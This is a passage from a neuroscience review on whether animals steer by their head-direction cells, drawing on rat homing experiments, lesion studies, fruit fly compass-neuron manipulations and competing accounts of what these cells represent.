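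Golob also reports that disturbing internal cues, but not external ones, impaired the rats' performance on this task, which complicates the obvious conclusion that they relied on the card. Disorientation may have made the rats trust the card less, since it also weakens the card's control over the cells. It is also possible that the rats used a sense of direction that these thalamic cells did not reflect.

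Weiss and colleagues (2017) had similarly mixed results with disoriented rats in a rectangular enclosure. According to Dudchenko and colleagues, the cells kept the same preferred directions over blocks of trials while the rats' choice of corner varied. But the rats became more accurate the longer the preferred directions had remained stable. Individual choices did not depend strictly on the cells, although a stable signal may have helped the rats learn.

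Rats can find a familiar exit even when their head-direction cells have lost most of their directional tuning. Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013), in *The head-direction signal is critical for navigation requiring a cognitive map*, recorded from rats moving about upside down, a posture that causes this loss. The rats had learned to reach an escape hole from two release points. They still found it from either of these, but not from a new one.

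Gibson and colleagues concluded that a rat needs the signal to plan a new route but not to follow a habit, such as heading for a particular landmark after release. The rats' success from familiar points is good evidence that they don't need the signal there. Their failure from the new point is weaker evidence that they need it to plan a route, because being upside down may disturb much else that planning requires.

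### Lesions that do surprisingly little

If rats depend on the signal, destroying the regions that produce it should leave them badly lost. Dudchenko and colleagues reviewed lesions at every main stage of the head-direction system and found that the effects were often mild or temporary. Lesions of the hippocampus, by contrast, severely impair performance on a range of spatial tasks.

Lesions of the lateral mammillary nuclei abolish directional firing in the anterior thalamus, which makes them especially useful for testing whether rats act on the signal. In 2005 Vann found that rats with these lesions performed normally in a T-maze, where a rat earns a reward by choosing one arm on the first run and the other on the next. The rats had only mild and temporary difficulty in the Morris water maze, a pool in which they swim to a hidden platform.

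Alternating between the arms of a maze seems to require a sense of direction, and normal rats can use one to do it. Van der Meer describes a 1966 experiment in which Douglas gave rats successive runs in similar T-mazes in different rooms. The rats kept alternating if the mazes were parallel, but chose at random if they were not. In a single maze, though, a rat can also recognise the arms by smell or choose a different place each time. Vann later tested alternation across two adjacent mazes in rats with mammillary lesions, and found a small impairment.

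Wilton and colleagues (2001) found a clear impairment in an ordinary T-maze after lesions of the anterior dorsal and lateral dorsal thalamus. Van der Meer points out that losing the signal in the anterior dorsal thalamus is a poor explanation for this impairment, because mammillary lesions should have removed the same signal, yet Vann's rats with those lesions alternated normally. Some of the apparent evidence that head-direction cells are useful may therefore come from damage to neurons with other functions.

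Another of Wilton's tests depended more heavily on direction. The rats had to find a platform at a fixed distance and compass direction from a cylinder in a pool, and the experimenters moved the cylinder between trials. Since the cylinder looked the same from every side, the rats could use it to locate the platform only if they already knew their heading. The lesioned rats did badly. Earlier work had found that rats could do this task after hippocampal lesions, so a general loss of spatial ability cannot explain the impairment. Still, the lesions destroyed whole regions, and nobody recorded from head-direction cells during the task.

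### Explaining the mixed results

Dudchenko and colleagues suggest several explanations. Tasks differ in the landmarks they offer, and rats can solve many tasks without knowing their heading. When one region is destroyed, others may still carry the signal. There may also be more than one class of head-direction cell, some more strongly tied to landmarks than others.

Surviving copies of the signal could explain some of the lesion results. Rats without a postsubiculum can still return to a home site when there are no visual landmarks around the apparatus, and cells in the thalamus remain directional after such damage. But this explanation does not fit the mammillary lesions well, because they remove the thalamic signal too. Those rats more likely could solve the mazes by other means.

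That explanation is reasonable, but whenever a rat's choices don't match its head-direction cells, one could dismiss the result by saying the rat must have been doing something else. To avoid this, van der Meer proposes choosing tasks that in theory require heading, then running control experiments to check that rats can't solve them another way.

The idea that landmarks matter makes the more definite prediction that cells and behaviour should agree best when the rat has to rely on its own movements. They do agree better in homing tasks than in boxes with cue cards. LaChance, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, found that the agreement also depends on which cells one records. They trained four rats to visit an unmarked zone 15 centimetres across in a square arena 120 centimetres wide. Each visit released pellets that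 scattered over the floor. The rats approached the zone from all directions, so they had learned a place rather than a particular path.

In some sessions the experimenters moved a white card from the south wall to an adjacent wall, and in others they added a second card opposite the first. They always released the rats at the south wall facing north, which helped the rats stay oriented. The rats mostly ignored the changes and kept visiting the correct zone, though when the experimenters moved the card clockwise, the rats did not spend significantly more time there than in one of the equivalent zones.

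Head-direction cells in the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum kept their preferred directions in all these sessions. But in the postrhinal cortex, which receives strong visual input, the preferred directions of directional cells turned by an average of 51 degrees when the card moved 90 degrees anticlockwise, and by 63 degrees when it moved 90 degrees clockwise. With two cards, these cells tended to fire in two opposite directions.

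An experimenter who had recorded only the postrhinal cells would have concluded that the rats ignored their head-direction cells. The postrhinal recordings came earlier in the rats' experience of the task, because the electrodes reached that area first, but LaChance and colleagues found no sign that experience explained the difference between the two areas. The entorhinal cells agreed with the rats' behaviour, and the moved card can't have caused the agreement, because neither the cells nor the rats followed it. But both stayed correctly aligned with the room, so the rats could have kept their bearings in some other way and behaved the same.

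### Why a homing error is better evidence

When head-direction cells signal the correct heading, a rat that follows them will go in the same direction as a rat that ignores them and finds its way by other reliable means, so an experimenter can tell the two apart only when the signal is wrong.

Suppose the preferred directions have drifted clockwise by an angle s, so that the cells for north now fire when the head points s degrees clockwise of north. A rat that wants to travel in direction g will turn until the cells for g are firing, and so it will set off in direction

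g + s.

If home is due south and the cells have drifted by 40 degrees, a rat that relies on them should head roughly south-west, while one that finds home by smell or sight should still go south. If the rat misses home by the angle of the drift, it is hard to explain the error by some other method of navigation.

The rat also has to work out where home is. If it starts at home and travels at speed v with heading θ, it can keep track of its position by adding up small movements:

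dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ.

Home is then in the direction opposite to (x, y). If the signalled heading is wrong by the same angle for the whole trip, the rat's estimate of the direction of home and its steering on the way back are both wrong by that angle, and the two errors cancel. The rat misses home only if the signal drifts during the trip. If the signal is accurate on the way out and then drifts by s, the rat's path home is off by s. If the signal instead drifts steadily by s along a straight outward path, the path home is off by about s/2, because half of the drift has already entered the rat's estimate of where home lies.

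This calculation separates drift from a change of reference direction. Aviation researchers call it Type I disorientation when pilots are wrong about where they are and do not know it. Van der Meer wanted rats to be wrong about their heading without knowing it, because rats that noticed the error might stop using the signal and look for other cues.

### Turning a rat without its noticing

In 1980 Mittelstaedt and Mittelstaedt tested homing in mother desert mice. They hid a mother's pups on a platform in the middle of a round arena, and when she found them she went straight back towards the nest at the edge. If the experimenters turned the platform too slowly for her inner ear to detect, she missed the nest by the angle of the turn. If they turned it faster, she compensated for the turn.

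Van der Meer, Richmond and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for the use of an internal sense of direction in homing*, developed a similar task for rats. As van der Meer describes it, a rat left a home box at the edge of a round table, fetched food from the centre and returned to the box to eat. After a few trips, a tube rose around the rat at the centre and confined it for a minute. Meanwhile, the experimenter cleaned the table, put a fresh box in the home position and added three more at 90-degree intervals. In some trials, the tube also turned by 90 degrees during that minute. The tube then came down, and the rat chose a box.

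| Turn of the tube | Shift in the cells' preferred directions | Direction of the rat's return, relative to home |
|---|---|---|
| 90° anticlockwise | 83° and 86° anticlockwise | 78° anticlockwise |
| 90° clockwise | 28° to 82° clockwise (three cells, mean 58°) | 122° clockwise |
| None | 53° and 63° anticlockwise | 48° anticlockwise |
| None | 36° and 88° anticlockwise | 42° anticlockwise |

The last two sessions are the most informative. When the tube turned, a smell or mark inside it could have caused the errors in the cells and the rat separately, and van der Meer wanted a further control to exclude this. But the cells drifted and the rat went wrong by a similar amount even when the tube and every cue in it stayed still.

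The sample is small, with 11 sessions from three rats and about eight cells. Van der Meer had implanted electrodes in 31 animals over two years, but only one of them contributed data, and colleagues had implanted the other two rats. In two of the sessions in the table, cells recorded together appeared to shift by very different amounts. Cells in a network with a single bump of activity should shift together, so some of these measurements were probably inaccurate.

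Van der Meer also tested whether rats need the head-direction system for this task. Rats with damage to the lateral mammillary nuclei homed significantly worse than rats that had the same surgery without the lesion. None of the seven lesions was complete, and rats with smaller lesions did about as badly as those with larger ones. Van der Meer suggests that partial damage may be enough to stop an attractor network working. The task was hard even for the control rats, which chose the right box first no more than half the time, compared with a quarter by chance.

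### Blindfolded rats and their cells

Valerio and Taube (2012) had more data. Their blindfolded rats left a refuge at the edge of a large round arena, searched for a food pellet and carried it back. Valerio and Taube measured how far each cell's preferred direction had shifted between the refuge and the pellet, before the rat started back, and compared this shift with the error in the rat's return.

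The correlation was 0.72, so the shift accounted for about half of the variance in the errors. In three example trials from Taube, the rat missed the refuge by 7.5, 8.5 and 42.2 degrees, and the cell had shifted by 8.6, 18.0 and 36.8 degrees in the same direction. A perfect match would be unlikely even if the rat relied entirely on its cells, because the effect of a drift depends on when it happens during the outward journey.

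When the rat got back to the refuge after an error, the cell's preferred direction often returned to its earlier value, which Taube calls resetting. One cell's preferred direction was 108 degrees in the refuge, 80 degrees during the next search, and 105 degrees when the rat came home. After larger errors, the cell more often kept its new preferred direction, which Taube calls remapping.

In one case of remapping, a cell's preferred direction started at 196 degrees and shifted by 63.8 degrees during the first trial, and the rat missed the refuge by 43.7 degrees. Back in the refuge, the cell's preferred direction was 125 degrees. On the second trial, it was still more than 70 degrees from the original, but it shifted by only about 5 degrees while the rat was out, and the rat missed the refuge by 14.5 degrees. The misalignment was now the same on the way out and the way back, so it no longer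 misdirected the rat.

This helps explain the results from Golob's rectangle. A rat using head-direction cells will go wrong if their preferred directions have changed since it last established where the goal was. A large shift before then need not cause an error.

### Making the signal drift on purpose

Valerio and Taube observed spontaneous drifts, whereas Butler and colleagues (2017) caused them by using light to silence the nucleus prepositus, a brainstem relay that carries information about turning to the head-direction system. In the dark, the cells' preferred directions became unstable, although the rats moved about as usual. With the same relay silenced, rats made directional errors in a homing task.

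Dudchenko and colleagues note that Butler and colleagues recorded the cells separately from the homing task. The sizes and directions of the homing errors were in the range one would predict from the recorded drift, but no one can match a particular error with the drift that preceded it. Valerio and Taube's recordings supply that trial-by-trial match, and the experiment by Butler and colleagues adds an intervention.

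Mice show a similar match in another part of the navigation system. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) recorded grid cells, which are entorhinal neurons that each fire at many places arranged in a triangular lattice. A mouse left its home base, searched a round arena for a lever, pressed it and returned home to collect a pellet. The experimenters rotated the arena between trials, moved the lever every fourth trial and ran about half of the trials in darkness. They also played white noise to mask sounds that might have guided the mouse.

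Peng and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the mouse's movements from the activity of its grid cells. In darkness, the inferred direction of movement gradually rotated away from the true direction, and it tended to rotate further the longer the mouse had searched. The angle of this drift predicted which way the mouse then headed for home. The drift was already correlated with the homeward direction during the search, before the mouse had pressed the lever. The analysis covered 24 sessions from seven mice. Half the sessions came from a single mouse, but the main results held without it.

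Grid cells need head-direction cells to fire normally, so a drifting heading signal should rotate the grid. But Peng and colleagues did not track head-direction cells in these trials, and they point out that a heading signal is not enough for homing. Earlier researchers impaired path integration with a molecular manipulation that disrupted grid cells but left head-direction cells intact. We would expect this if the animal must combine heading with distance to work out where home is.

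Cells in the hippocampus also predict where a mouse will go in this task, according to *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*. If several kinds of cell predict the same error, the correlation alone can't show which of them the animal uses. All of them could be relaying an error that arose elsewhere, or some could be receiving it from others.

The remaining common cause is the animal's sense of turning. If a rat misjudges a turn, its head-direction cells will drift, and so will any other part of the brain that tracks turns, including one that steers the rat home without using the head-direction cells. Butler and colleagues did not exclude this possibility, because the nucleus prepositus lies upstream of the cells and other circuits may depend on it too. To exclude it, an experimenter would have to move the bump directly, without affecting the sense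 of turning, and see whether the animal changed course by the same angle. That is very difficult in a rat, because the cells for any one direction are scattered among cells for all the others.

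## Flies: moving the activity and watching the fly turn

Experimenters can move the bump in a fruit fly. The cells that track the fly's heading, called EPG cells or compass neurons, have their dendrites in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Each cell's dendrites occupy one wedge, and neighbouring wedges correspond to neighbouring headings. The circle that modellers imagine in a rat is therefore a physical ring in a fly, and a microscope can image the whole ring at once. Geneticists can also breed flies in which one type of cell glows when it is active, responds to light or to a chemical, or stops transmitting signals.

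### One bump on a real ring

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held flies' heads still and let them walk on a foam ball floating on air. When a fly tried to turn, a bright stripe moved across the surrounding screen as a landmark would appear to if the fly had really turned. A single bump of activity, about 82 degrees wide at half its height, moved round the ring in step with the stripe.

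The angle between the bump and the stripe varied from fly to fly, and sometimes between trials with the same fly, so no particular wedge stands for "stripe straight ahead". When Seelig and Jayaraman replaced the stripe with a scene of many stripes, there was still one bump of about the same width. If the activity had been a map of the scene, it would have been broader and more complicated. Two identical stripes also produced one bump, though it occasionally switched between alignments with the scene.

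Seelig and Jayaraman also put flies through several of the tests used on rats. When the stripe jumped by 60 or 120 degrees, the bump moved to match, sometimes at once and sometimes slowly. When they changed the gain so that the stripe turned more or less than the fly did, the bump nearly always followed the stripe. A separate group of flies walked in complete darkness without first seeing the stripe while on the ball. Their bump followed the fly's own turns, but it failed to track very slow ones and gradually drifted. If a fly stood still in the dark, the bump's position could persist for more than 30 seconds. Even when the activity had faded, it reappeared in the expected wedge once the fly moved again.

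Kim and colleagues (2017) then used light to activate EPG cells at a chosen place on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared, as one would expect of a ring attractor. Stimulating single head-direction cells in rodents had not shown whether the cells influence one another. In the fly they evidently do, directly or through other cells, since activity in one part of the ring stopped activity in another. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, the fly's wiring also resembles that of a ring attractor, which nobody has yet been able to show in mammals.

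### Flies with silenced compass neurons

Flies can travel for a long time at an arbitrary angle to a distant light, a behaviour called menotaxis. In principle, a fly could do this without a compass by keeping the light's image at one spot on its eye. Giraldo and colleagues (2018) tested whether flies need the EPG cells for menotaxis. In a flight simulator with an artificial sun, each normal fly chose its own course and remembered it between flights. Flies with silenced EPG cells flew towards the sun instead of holding arbitrary courses. Menotaxis therefore requires the EPG cells, as *Heading choices of flying Drosophila under changing angles of polarized light* notes, but flying towards a light does not.

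Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a similar division using wind. Their flies walked on a ball with a bar on a screen as a landmark, and turned upwind when a ring of tubes blew air from a constant direction in the virtual world. After 30 seconds the experimenters switched off the air and abruptly shifted the bar by 180 degrees, and normal flies turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced EPG cells also turned upwind while the air was on, but did not return to that direction afterwards.

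These results are easier to interpret than those of most lesions in rats, because the silenced flies could still sense the light or the wind and steer by it. They could no longer hold a course unless an immediate stimulus specified it. But silencing a signal cannot show how a fly would behave if the signal were present but wrong.

### Pushing the bump

Green and colleagues (2019) ran that test. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, their flies often kept a bright bar at the same angle for tens of minutes. When the bar jumped, the flies slowed and turned until it was back at that angle, and they turned harder after larger jumps. The researchers then rotated the bump by stimulating the compass system. The flies again slowed and turned, by an angle that matched the bump's rotation.

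Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, repeated the manipulation while recording from a neuron involved in steering. They targeted PEN1 neurons, which normally carry information about turning to the EPG cells. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how such signals move the bump round the ring. The team gave PEN1 neurons a receptor for the chemical ATP, then puffed ATP onto them. After a puff, the bump jumped as if the fly had turned. In flies without the added receptor, the bump rarely jumped after a puff.

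The bump returned to its original position in 40 percent of trials. The flies usually turned in the direction that brought it back by the shorter route, whether it had jumped clockwise (18 trials) or anticlockwise (35 trials). This comparison covers only trials in which the bump returned, so it shows which way the flies turned when they corrected the jump, but not how reliably they corrected it.

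Flies also often fail to correct for real shifts of the landmark, so forty percent is not as low as it may seem. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) counted corrections after 157 of 701 visual jumps of 90 degrees and 91 of 624 jumps of 180 degrees. A fly has no reason to turn back if it wasn't keeping to a particular course.

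The steering neuron, DNa02, runs from the brain to the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Flies have one on each side, and the difference between their firing rates predicts how fast the fly turns. DNa02 often fired a burst just before the corrective turn. Only two synapses separate it from the compass neurons, so Rayshubskiy and colleagues could follow the effect of the puff from the displaced bump to a command to the legs.

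### Comparing heading with a goal

To decide which way to turn, the fly also needs a signal for the direction it is trying to go. Mussells Pires and colleagues found one in FC2 cells, in the fan-shaped body, a neighbouring part of the brain, where activity also forms a bump. Over whole recordings, the position of the bar had a correlation of 0.88 with the EPG bump and 0.61 with the FC2 bump, so anyone looking only for information about heading would have found it in both.

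The experimenters jumped the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. On trials where the fly afterwards returned to its old course, the EPG bump had moved by about 90 degrees, whereas the FC2 bump had, on average, stayed in place. Similarly, Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023), in *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, found neurons in butterflies steering their flight by a virtual sun whose tuning followed the goal and did not change when a disturbance altered the animal's heading.

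Mussells Pires and colleagues then used a laser to place the FC2 bump at one of two positions, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The flies took up courses that differed by 166 degrees on average, close to the 173 degrees expected from the laser positions.

Both 2024 papers trace the comparison to PFL3 cells, which receive the heading signal in one part of the brain and the goal signal in another. One population promotes right turns and the other promotes left turns. Each population receives a copy of the heading shifted by an angle s, which is 67.5 degrees in the model by Westeinde and colleagues. Let H be the signalled heading and G the goal, both measured clockwise from north. The right-turn cells compare G with H + s, and the left-turn cells compare G with H − s.

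Each cell adds its two inputs. If θ is the cell's position in the array, the input to a right-turn cell is

cos(θ − H − s) + cos(θ − G).

If the cells simply passed this sum on, the positive and negative values would cancel across the population, and the total would reveal nothing about the match. The cells therefore have to respond disproportionately to large inputs. Mussells Pires and colleagues measured the actual response curve, but squaring the input is a convenient approximation for working by hand. The average outputs of the two populations are then

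R = 1 + cos(G − H − s) and L = 1 + cos(G − H + s),

and their difference is

R − L = 2 sin(s) × sin(G − H).

A positive difference turns the fly right and a negative one turns it left. Suppose the goal is due east, at 90 degrees, and the fly is heading 50 degrees, roughly north-east. The right-turn copy of its heading is 117.5 degrees, which is 27.5 degrees from the goal. The left-turn copy is −17.5 degrees, which is 107.5 degrees from the goal. The right-turn cells match the goal better, so the fly turns right.

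| Signalled heading | R | L | R − L | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 1.89 | 0.70 | +1.19 | Right |
| 90° (the goal) | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | None |
| 130° | 0.70 | 1.89 | −1.19 | Left |
| 270° (opposite the goal) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | None |

The last row shows a defect, because a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly in this position, and they attribute this to a third population, the PFL2 cells, whose copy of the heading is shifted by 180 degrees. These cells are most active when the fly faces away from the goal. Stimulating them made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and walk backwards if they had been walking forwards. Because PFL2 cells raise turning speed mainly when the error is large, the fly can correct large errors quickly without overshooting after small ones.

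Experiments, including some that interfered with the cells, also support the PFL3 part of the scheme. PFL3 activity differed between the two sides about a tenth of a second before the fly turned. Stimulating PFL3 cells on one side turned the fly towards that side, while equally strong activity in the similar PFL1 cells did not. Silencing some of the 24 PFL3 cells (about ten per fly, by one estimate) reduced the number of wind directions that flies could remember by between 0.55 and 1.33 out of six. The model had predicted a loss about this small.

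### What moving the bump adds

The formula predicts opposite turns for the two bumps. Shifting the goal signal 40 degrees clockwise should make the fly turn 40 degrees clockwise, while shifting the heading signal the same way should make it turn 40 degrees *anticlockwise* to correct the apparent error. As predicted, flies followed the FC2 (goal) bump to new courses and turned to cancel the displacement of the EPG (heading) bump. A tuning curve could not have separated the two roles, because a fly's heading matches its goal when it is on course.

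Moving the bump can also produce a clear case of misrepresentation. Suppose a fly in the dark is heading toward its goal, due east (90 degrees), and a push to the bump changes the signalled heading to 50 degrees. According to the model, the fly should turn right by 40 degrees and then stop, because the signalled heading is 90 degrees again. Its actual heading is now 130 degrees. The simplest explanation for the 40-degree error in its course is that its heading signal is wrong by 40 degrees. In rats, researchers had to wait for such errors or provoke them by disturbing the animals' sense of turning.

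The comparison also removes a difficulty about the ring, namely that nothing in its shape determines which point stands for north. Suppose a fly's bump is displaced from the true heading by an arbitrary angle c. If the goal signal has the same displacement, the circuit computes

(G + c) − (H + c) = G − H,

and c disappears. The fly never needs to know where north is on the ring, provided both signals use the same reference direction. The laser experiment supports this. Stimulating the same part of the fan-shaped body sent different flies in different directions relative to the bar, but for each fly the direction was consistent.

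If c changed between storing a goal and using it, the fly would head in the wrong direction, much as a rat does when its cells drift on the way out. Yet flies keep goals for a long time. Pae, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Drosophila require both green and UV wavelengths for sun orientation*, found that flies resumed their preferred heading after stopping for up to two hours. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, extended this result with flies kept on a treadmill in virtual reality for at least two weeks. Either c stays constant over such periods or the fly updates the stored goal when c changes. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the fly updates the goal, but they did not test this.

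### Artificial activity and other animals

A puff of ATP or a laser may produce activity that never occurs in an undisturbed brain, and a fly might turn because the stimulation startles it or spreads to other circuits. PEN1 neurons are a particular concern because they carry the turning signal. If they also influence steering by another route, the puff could make the fly turn even if the bump played no part.

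Startle would not explain why the direction of the turn depended on which way the bump had jumped. The other route is harder to exclude from the puff alone, but a jump of the bar produces the same kind of corrective turn without artificial stimulation. The jump also changes what the fly sees, which the puff does not, so taken alone it could have caused the turn by a purely visual route. Both manipulations move the bump, and silencing the EPG cells prevents flies from holding a remembered course, so it would be a considerable coincidence if the bump were irrelevant in every case.

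Most of these flies were also glued in place. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports experiments on freely moving flies. Disrupting the part of the circuit that stabilises the bump impaired orientation memory differently from disrupting the part that updates it. This makes it less likely that the compass matters only on a treadmill, though the researchers did not displace the bump in those flies.

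A more serious question is whether the result holds for mammals, since the wiring varies even among insects. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the circuits of flies and locusts and found that both can work as ring attractors, but that the fly's responds faster and the locust's tolerates more noise. Mammals probably don't have PFL3 cells, but they could still compare heading with a goal in some other way. Mussells Pires and colleagues point to neurons in the bat hippocampus that fire when a landing perch is at a particular angle to the bat's heading, much as the combined activity of the PFL3 cells on one side depends on the goal's angle to the fly's heading. Sit and Goard liken the mouse neurons that signalled a changing heading while the head was clamped to the fly's compass neurons.

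The fly experiments therefore show that a brain can use a ring of direction cells as a heading signal, and how it does so. They support the same conclusion about rats by analogy. The direct evidence that rats steer by their head-direction cells is still mainly that their homing errors match the drift in the cells' preferred directions.

### A separate bump for direction of travel

Flies do not always move the way they face, particularly in a crosswind. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) showed a bright dot that served as a sun to tethered flies in flight. They moved a field of dimmer dots below the flies to simulate travel in six directions relative to the body. The EPG bump followed the sun as the fly steered. A second bump, in cells called hΔB, moved away from the EPG bump by the simulated angle of travel. If a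 fly faces east while drifting to its right, the EPG bump signals east and the hΔB bump signals south. The two bumps also separated when flies walked sideways or backwards on a ball.

The fly's brain computes its direction of travel from its heading signal. It makes four copies of the heading signal, shifted by 45 and 135 degrees to each side, scales each copy by how much the fly is moving along that axis, and adds them. When the fly slides directly to its right, the copies shifted 45 and 135 degrees to the right are the largest, and their sum points 90 degrees to the right of the heading. Lyu and colleagues silenced the EPG cells and watched a related group of cells that normally follows the direction of travel. These cells still had a bump, but it no longer tracked the landmark.

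At least two circuits use the EPG bump as a heading. The steering circuit compares it with a goal, and the travel circuit adds to it the angle at which the fly is moving relative to its body. This partly meets Yetman's demand that a representation should serve more than one task. The EPG cells are also unlikely to represent direction of travel, since the fly has a separate signal for that. The experiments cannot show whether the cells track the direction of the head or of the body. Westeinde and colleagues, for example, fixed each fly's head to its body, so the two directions were always the same.

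## Which direction the cells represent: rival readings

In the fly, heading and direction of travel have separate bumps, so they are fairly easy to tell apart. In rats and mice, a head-direction cell could represent at least five things: the head's current direction, its direction a moment from now, the animal's estimate of its current direction, the direction of travel, or the head's direction relative to local landmarks. When a rat forages in one familiar enclosure, all five produce nearly the same tuning curve. The table shows where they differ for a cell whose preferred direction is north.

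| The cell represents | In a fast right turn it fires most | Rat faces north but moves east | Second room with landmarks reversed | Signal drifts 40° in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction now | At north | Fires | Prefers north | Wrong by 40° |
| Head direction a moment ahead | Just before north | Fires | Prefers north | Wrong by 40° |
| Estimated head direction | Where the rat takes north to be | Fires | Prefers north if the rat is oriented | Not wrong |
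| Direction of travel | When the rat moves north | Silent | Prefers north | Wrong by 40° |
| Direction relative to local landmarks | At north | Fires | Prefers south | Wrong by 40° |
| *Result* | Just before north in several regions | Most directional cells fire | Classic cells prefer north, some others south | Recordings alone cannot decide |

### A few hundredths of a second early

In several brain regions, head-direction cells fire slightly before the head reaches their preferred direction. *Thalamus and claustrum control parallel layer 1 circuits in retrosplenial cortex* gives a definition of this lead. If a cell has a lead of A seconds and the head turns at ω degrees per second, the cell's preferred direction shifts from θ to

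θ − ωA.

In *Retrosplenial and postsubicular head direction cells compared during visual landmark discrimination*, Lozano, Page and colleagues (2017) measured a lead of about 48 milliseconds in the retrosplenial cortex. If the head turns right at 200 degrees per second, a north cell with that lead fires fastest when the head is still 9.6 degrees short of north. In a left turn it fires fastest 9.6 degrees short on the other side, and when the head isn't turning there is no offset. Tuning curves plotted separately for right and left turns at that speed are therefore 19.2 degrees apart, and researchers can find the lead by calculating the time shift that makes them coincide.

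According to work from the 1990s by Taube, Muller, Stackman, Blair and Sharp, the firing of head-direction cells leads the head's actual direction by roughly 25 milliseconds in the anterior thalamus and 40 to 70 milliseconds in the lateral mammillary nucleus, with little or no lead in the postsubiculum.

The lead rules out the idea that every head-direction cell tracks exactly where the head points at that instant. It is weaker evidence that the cells represent future heading, because a cell that adds the current turning speed times the lead time, A, to the current heading would also fire early. That sum differs from the actual future heading only when the turning speed changes, and then by about ½A² times the acceleration. For a lead of 48 milliseconds and a turn slowing by 2,000 degrees per second squared, the difference is 2.3 degrees, which would be very hard to detect in a tuning curve.

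It also takes time for a signal to reach other neurons and influence movement, so a signal that runs 48 milliseconds early might be about right by the time the animal uses it. The lead varies from region to region, so if it were part of what the cells represent, then what they represent would change at each relay. It seems simpler to say that all these cells represent heading, with different timing.

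### Facing one way and moving another

*Head direction is coded more strongly than movement direction in a population of entorhinal neurons* (Raudies et al., 2015) examined periods when rats' heads pointed one way while they moved another. Of 758 entorhinal cells, 21 were tuned to head direction alone, 5 to both directions, and none to movement direction alone.

If researchers don't separate the two directions in this way, many cells appear to be tuned to both. *Sharp Tuning of Head Direction and Angular Head Velocity Cells* reports a large overlap in the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, although the tuning to head direction was stronger.

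At least one brain region has cells that represent direction of travel. In *Rat thalamic neurons encode complex combinations of heading and movement directions*, researchers carried rats forwards and backwards on a moving stage. Some neurons in the anterodorsal thalamus, where head-direction cells are common, fired when the stage moved north, whichever way the rat faced. The head-direction cells beside them follow the head when the two directions differ, so these neurons are not evidence that head-direction cells represent travel.

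### Cells that reverse at a doorway

Some cells do represent direction relative to local landmarks. In 2017 Jacob and colleagues let rats explore two connected rooms that looked identical but were rotated 180 degrees from each other, so if the landmark card was at the north end of one room, it was at the south end of the other. One room smelled of lemon and the other of vanilla, so the rats could tell which they were in. *Landmark-Based Updating of the Head Direction System by Retrosplenial Cortex* (Page and Jeffery, 2018) describes three kinds of directional cell in the recordings. Classic head-direction cells kept the same preferred direction in both rooms. A second group reversed their preferred direction when the rat went through the doorway. A third group had two opposite preferred directions within each room, and the stronger of the two switched between rooms.

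Jacob and colleagues recorded reversing cells and classic cells at the same time, so the reversals did not mean that the rat's whole sense of direction had flipped. The reversing cells also continued to reverse in darkness, so they were probably not responding only to the sight of the card.

Zhang, Grieves and Jeffery (2022), in *Environment Symmetry Drives a Multidirectional Code in Rat Retrosplenial Cortex*, added an apparatus of four square rooms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. Many cells had four preferred directions across the whole apparatus. Some of these cells had one preferred direction in each room, but others had all four within a single room, apparently because the rats had learned the whole layout. Classic head-direction cells in the same area had narrower tuning curves and fired more in bursts.

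A cell that prefers south in the second room would be wrong by 180 degrees if it represented direction relative to the whole apparatus, but right in both rooms if it represented direction relative to each room's own layout. Page and Jeffery suggest that the brain might need both kinds of signal because an animal uses stable landmarks to correct its sense of direction, but needs a sense of direction to find out which landmarks are stable. In their model, the brain compares the activity of cells that follow the local view with the overall heading signal, and landmarks that consistently agree with that signal become able to reset it.

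Landmarks can also change the tuning of some cells without rotating the whole population. Kornienko and colleagues (2018), in *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region*, put mice on a square platform with a different pattern of lights on each of two adjacent walls. They switched between the patterns every two minutes, forty times, and left an ordinary cue card in place. Of 93 head-direction cells in and around the entorhinal cortex, 59 changed their preferred direction significantly with the lights. Some cells almost stopped firing under one of the patterns.

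The size of the change depended on whether a cell fired in time with the theta rhythm. The 59 theta-rhythmic cells changed less, and pairs of them kept their relations to each other. The 34 non-rhythmic cells changed more, and the nine pairs recorded simultaneously did not change together. Kornienko and colleagues found no clear sign that the non-rhythmic cells' preferred directions varied with the mouse's position on the platform, as they should have if the cells were signalling the bearing of a light from the mouse. A cell that is active only under one pattern seems to carry information about the combination of a heading and a visual setting.

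Dudchenko and colleagues therefore distinguish "traditional" head-direction cells, which depend on the vestibular system, from "sensory" ones, which depend on features of the surroundings. They suggest that the two types may support different spatial abilities. If they are right, an experimenter who asks what head-direction cells represent has to specify which type.

### Two peaks in one tuning curve

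Some cells have two preferred directions even without a change in the landmarks. Long and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, found 106 such cells among 1,282 neurons recorded in rats in a single open arena. The two peaks were usually about 90 or 180 degrees apart. Spikes from the two peaks had matching shapes, which suggests that they came from one cell rather than from two ordinary cells recorded on the same wire.

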